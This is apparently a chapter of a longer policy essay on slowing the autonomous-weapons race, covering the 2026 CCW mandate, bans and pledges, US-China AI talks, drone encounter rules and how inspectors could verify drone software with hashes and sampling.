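A government would find it easier to keep waiting for its reviewers if its rivals had agreed to wait too. States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly under the CCW, but nearly all the proposals concern what these weapons may do, not how fast states develop and change them. In November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties agreed to develop an "instrument" on such weapons within two years, without deciding whether it will be binding. Hotlines and rules for encounters between drones could slow a crisis, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. But compliance with limits on software is very hard to check.

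### Two more years in Geneva

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the CCW's review conference of 16–21 November to launch negotiations on rules against machines killing without human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations by September, including 70 CCW parties, or 55 per cent of the membership. But the CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings.

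Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV gives the word as "elaborate". Over two years, a group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports.

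The wording of the parties' mandates has advanced slowly. At the previous review conference, in 2021, they agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" over ten days of meetings, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The 2024–2026 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and the new one is for the instrument itself. But the parties still disagree about whether it should be binding, as they did in 2021, when the United States, Russia, India and Israel did most to block a treaty.

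The two-year mandate is also a compromise. In early October the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, thought one year was enough for a binding one. Two years is still long compared with the pace of change in Ukraine. If battlefield technology lasts four to six weeks, as The Strategist estimated for early 2025, armies will replace it 17 to 26 times before the experts finish.

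In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that set up consultations but did not mandate negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The resolution also recognised the risks of an arms race, miscalculation and escalation. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a stronger resolution urging negotiations. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports 163 votes in favour, five against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus) and nine abstentions, including China. Support barely fell even though the second resolution was more demanding. But neither vote obliges any state to negotiate, and the states whose weapons matter most to an arms race opposed the 2026 resolution or abstained.

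### Bans, existing law and pledges

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately foresee or control, bans those designed or used to attack people directly, and restricts the rest. Cordula Droege of the ICRC says the aim is to set "red lines", not to ban all autonomous weapons, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. The ICRC warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that an arms race is accelerating the development and use of these weapons.

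The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. An indiscriminate attack is unlawful no matter how the attacker chose the target, and commanders and states remain responsible for it. Other governments see a gap in accountability because the law places duties on people and states, not machines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, described this disagreement in a Reuters interview republished in Red Roads Media's *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026).

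States also disagree about what existing law requires. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC consider human control and judgement an implicit legal requirement, while the United States calls them useful guidance. On the American view, a state could lawfully field a sufficiently accurate weapon even if no person could intervene. This view has some appeal, because banning a whole category of weapons might rule out a machine that would hit fewer civilians than frightened soldiers would. But it leaves each state to judge its own weapons, and governments often reject outside criticism, as the United States did after the UN mission's findings on the school in Minab.

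China's position lies between those of the ICRC and the United States. It says it would support a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes as calculated ambiguity. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among 40 countries calling for new law, but noted that China wanted to ban only the use of these weapons. Under such a ban, a state could still legally develop, test and stockpile them, and its rivals would have to prepare in case it broke the ban.

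Definitions could also create loopholes. China, Israel, Russia and the United States want the rules to cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons. Most states object that this might exclude weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore would count a weapon as autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages targets, partly to avoid including guided missiles. If a separate command system identified 20 possible targets and a drone chose one of them, its owner could claim the drone fell outside the definition.

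Voluntary declarations don't need everyone's consent, but the major powers have lost interest in them. Governments have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. China endorsed the declaration from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and the United States was among more than 60 countries that supported the declaration from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel declined. Hiebert writes that this last declaration drew on an expert commission's report, which called for human responsibility throughout a system's life, from design and testing to use. Those recommendations address the problem of fast development more directly than most proposals in Geneva. Hiebert wants middle powers to keep working on a code of conduct until the larger ones see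 its value.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then adopt strict rules without Russian or American consent, but the rules would not bind either country. Russia, the United States and China never joined the landmine treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave it because they feared an attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could still affect countries outside it, for instance if its members refused to sell them parts or let them station such weapons on members' territory. Bruun and colleagues found that in 2025 most states still thought the CCW was the best place to work on the issue.

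### Would any of these slow development?

None of the main proposals limits how often a state may update a weapon or sets a minimum testing time for updates. The expert group adopted its final report in September. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text, and that the final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability and reliability. If the new instrument follows that report, it will mostly contain rules for using autonomous weapons, and each government will decide how to develop and update its own.

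The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would probably slow development the most. A developer would have to show after each update that commanders could still foresee what the weapon would do. That could take thousands of test images, as in the earlier example of an error rate for civilian vehicles. The delay would depend heavily on how much evidence the treaty required, since a lenient government could accept an automated test that ran overnight.

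A ban on weapons that target people would remove one kind of weapon from the competition. But states could keep racing to build drones that hunt tanks, interceptors that shoot down drones, and jammers. They could also gain experience with software that recognises vehicles, and quickly adapt it to recognise people if the treaty collapsed.

States could also agree on a minimum standard for legal reviews of weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, such as requiring independent test data for every change to a weapon's targeting functions, and could publish their review procedures. This might do more to address the speed of automated development than a ban on particular weapons. The United States and Russia might also accept it more readily, because it would build on existing law, which they consider sufficient. The United States is not a party to the protocol but could adopt the same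 standard as national policy.

Rival states could agree to wait only if each would rather wait when the other does, as in the stag hunt game. They would also need a way to show that both were waiting.

### The American and Chinese talks

A hotline is meant to keep an incident from becoming a war, without limiting weapons development. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to begin a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. The two militaries were also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

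The American announcement gave no start date for the AI channel. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share. The two governments need to settle these questions before an incident. If a Chinese patrol drone fires on an American one, an American officer should already know whom to call, and a Chinese officer should have permission to admit a fault before the investigation ends.

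A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Even a prompt answer would come too late to interrupt an exchange of fire that takes seconds, but it would help leaders decide afterwards whether the other side meant to attack.

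On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both countries could benefit, since Bresnick found that Chinese specialists worried about their country's weak testing, and American forces are safer if Chinese weapons don't attack them by mistake. But better tests can also help a rival field a working weapon sooner. In September Trump had said of America's lead, "I'm not looking to open it up", and had added that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

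Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments described the result differently. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's risks and always keep it under human control. The newspaper did not report a pledge about military decisions. Xi may have made one in private, but a promise that only one government describes is a weak basis for restraint.

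Bessent's statements also differ in scope. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that he said in the same interview that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an offensive and the drones then chose their own targets, that would satisfy a rule about launching operations but break a rule that people must be involved in every military decision. "Involved" is also vague enough to cover the role people played in choosing the targets on the day American missiles hit the school in Minab.

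Bessent, asked how the agreement fitted with winning the AI race, said the two were very different matters and that the United States "must stay ahead". Governments can compete in research while limiting what their weapons do in a crisis, as the United States and the Soviet Union often did. But the race can undermine those limits. If each new generation of weapons leaves less time to respond, commanders will find it harder to keep a promise that a person will make the decision.

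On the same trip, Trump told the summit of Pacific Rim leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The next day he said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He may see no contradiction, since a deal between two leaders leaves the United States freer than a treaty with 128 parties. The two men expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

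### People and nuclear launch

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the two countries, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Nobody can verify that they keep this promise, but neither leader has much reason to break it, because a machine that could launch on its own would threaten his own authority as well as his enemy. The pledge makes sense even for a state that distrusts its rival, as did Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969.

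The pledge covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the information that decision is based on. An AI system could still analyse the radar data, estimate the chance of an attack and recommend a response to a president with ten minutes to decide. A stronger agreement might require two independent kinds of sensor, such as Petrov's satellites and ground radars, to warn of an attack before anyone considered a launch.

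Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke of reducing their number and the risk of their use, and Xi repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported that analysts expected no major agreement.

### When drones meet, and when states test them

Rival navies already have rules for dangerous encounters. A 1972 agreement barred American and Soviet ships from simulating attacks on each other, such as by aiming guns, and officers from both sides met every year to discuss incidents. In 2014, China, the United States and 19 other countries adopted a voluntary code for unplanned meetings at sea. These rules depend on a captain who can judge the situation and use a radio. To apply them to uncrewed systems, states would have to write them into software,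 with a minimum distance, a recognisable signal and a set response to gunfire.

A limit on returning fire could end the fighting in the earlier example of a border clash. There the fighting grew because side A's drones returned 0.9 times the force they received and side B's returned 1.2 times. If both sides agreed to a limit of 0.9, each exchange would be 19 per cent weaker than the last (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), and the fighting would soon die out. A could also stop the growth alone by cutting its response to 0.8, which would lower the product of the two responses to 0.96. After 30 exchanges, the fighting would be at 29 per cent of its original strength. But A would probably lose more drones than B, which gives it a reason to want a joint rule.

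States could also agree that drones must withdraw for ten minutes after any exchange of fire, much like the five-second trading halt of 2010. But each army would have to program the pause into its own drones and trust its rival to do the same.

One advantage of encounter rules is that each side can watch the other's behaviour. If B's drones have kept their distance in 200 encounters, A has some evidence that B follows the rule. A software update can suddenly make that evidence useless. States could reduce this problem by announcing the date of each update to their patrol drones, without revealing what it changes. A would then know to be cautious for a while after B's update, though it might also take the opportunity to probe the new software for weaknesses.

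Governments already give notice of some weapons tests. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. Their agreement does not cover cruise missiles, such as the one India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022, and accidental launches cannot be announced in advance.

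Giving notice of a test works best when a rival can see the test and might misread it, such as when a large drone swarm flies near a border. Notice would reveal little about the pace of software development, since engineers can run thousands of simulated attacks in an office.

### Two identical drones

A software update can turn a strike drone whose operator chooses each target into an autonomous weapon without changing how it looks or what it weighs. The update could be sent by radio overnight and let the drone choose a target itself if it loses contact. The drone would still have the same camera, computer, radio and warhead as one that had not been updated. The change may be small, because software that can recognise and follow a tank chosen by an operator can also be used to find one.

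Suppose a treaty bans autonomous strike drones and allows foreign inspectors to visit the base. They could learn something from each of these checks:

| Check | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the drone | Whether it has a camera and a computer powerful enough to choose targets | What software the computer runs |
| Flying it past a dummy tank with the radio link cut | That it is autonomous, if it attacks | A function that works only in other conditions |
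| Comparing its software with an approved version | That the two match that day | A different version installed the next day |
| Reading its records after an attack | Whether an operator approved the target | Records that the owner altered or the explosion destroyed |

Inspectors could compare software without reading it by using a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a program and almost certainly changes if anyone alters the program. They would check the hash of a drone's software against that of the approved version. They would have to read the memory chip directly, because a dishonest owner could program the drone to report the expected hash. Someone would also have to confirm beforehand that the approved version needs an operator's permission to attack. The owner would not want a rival to study the code, since the rival might find a way to fool the drone. A trusted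 third country could study it instead, but even with full access it might struggle to predict the behaviour of a neural network, whose workings are spread over millions of numbers.

Inspectors wouldn't need to check every drone. If a base has 1,000 drones and 50 have the forbidden update, a random sample of 60 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of the 50. But this works only if the inspectors arrive before the owner can restore the old software. If the owner can do that by radio in an hour and the treaty gives a day's notice, the chance of catching the violation falls to almost zero, and the owner could reinstall the forbidden version after the inspectors left.

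American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem with MIRVs, which satellites could not count. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, which never formally entered into force, they agreed to count every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as if it carried them. A comparable rule for drones would count every drone of a model as autonomous if that model had ever attacked autonomously in a test. But missile tests were visible from far away, while a state can test a drone's targeting software in simulation or on a small range.

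A stricter rule would cover any drone that a software update could make autonomous. The draft definition in *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the CCW expert group's working document, covers a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, but states could disagree about whether "can" includes software that nobody has installed yet. If it did, the rule would cover a large share of modern strike drones, including many that always have a pilot, and few armies would give those up.

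States could make human control easier to inspect by building it into the hardware. If the firing circuit in a drone's warhead physically required a radio signal from an operator, an inspector could examine the circuit, and no software update could bypass it. But an enemy could then disable the drone by jamming the signal, so armies would have to give up resistance to jamming, one of autonomy's main military benefits.

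Hashes might also help verify an agreement about speed. Suppose two states promise to wait 30 days before fielding any update. Each would publish the hash of a new version when its review begins. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the code, but an inspector who later opened a drone could check that its software matched a hash published at least 30 days earlier. A state could cheat by publishing hashes for hundreds of versions in advance and choosing one later, so the agreement would also have to limit how many hashes each side could publish. The inspector would still have no proof that anyone had spent the 30 days reviewing the software.
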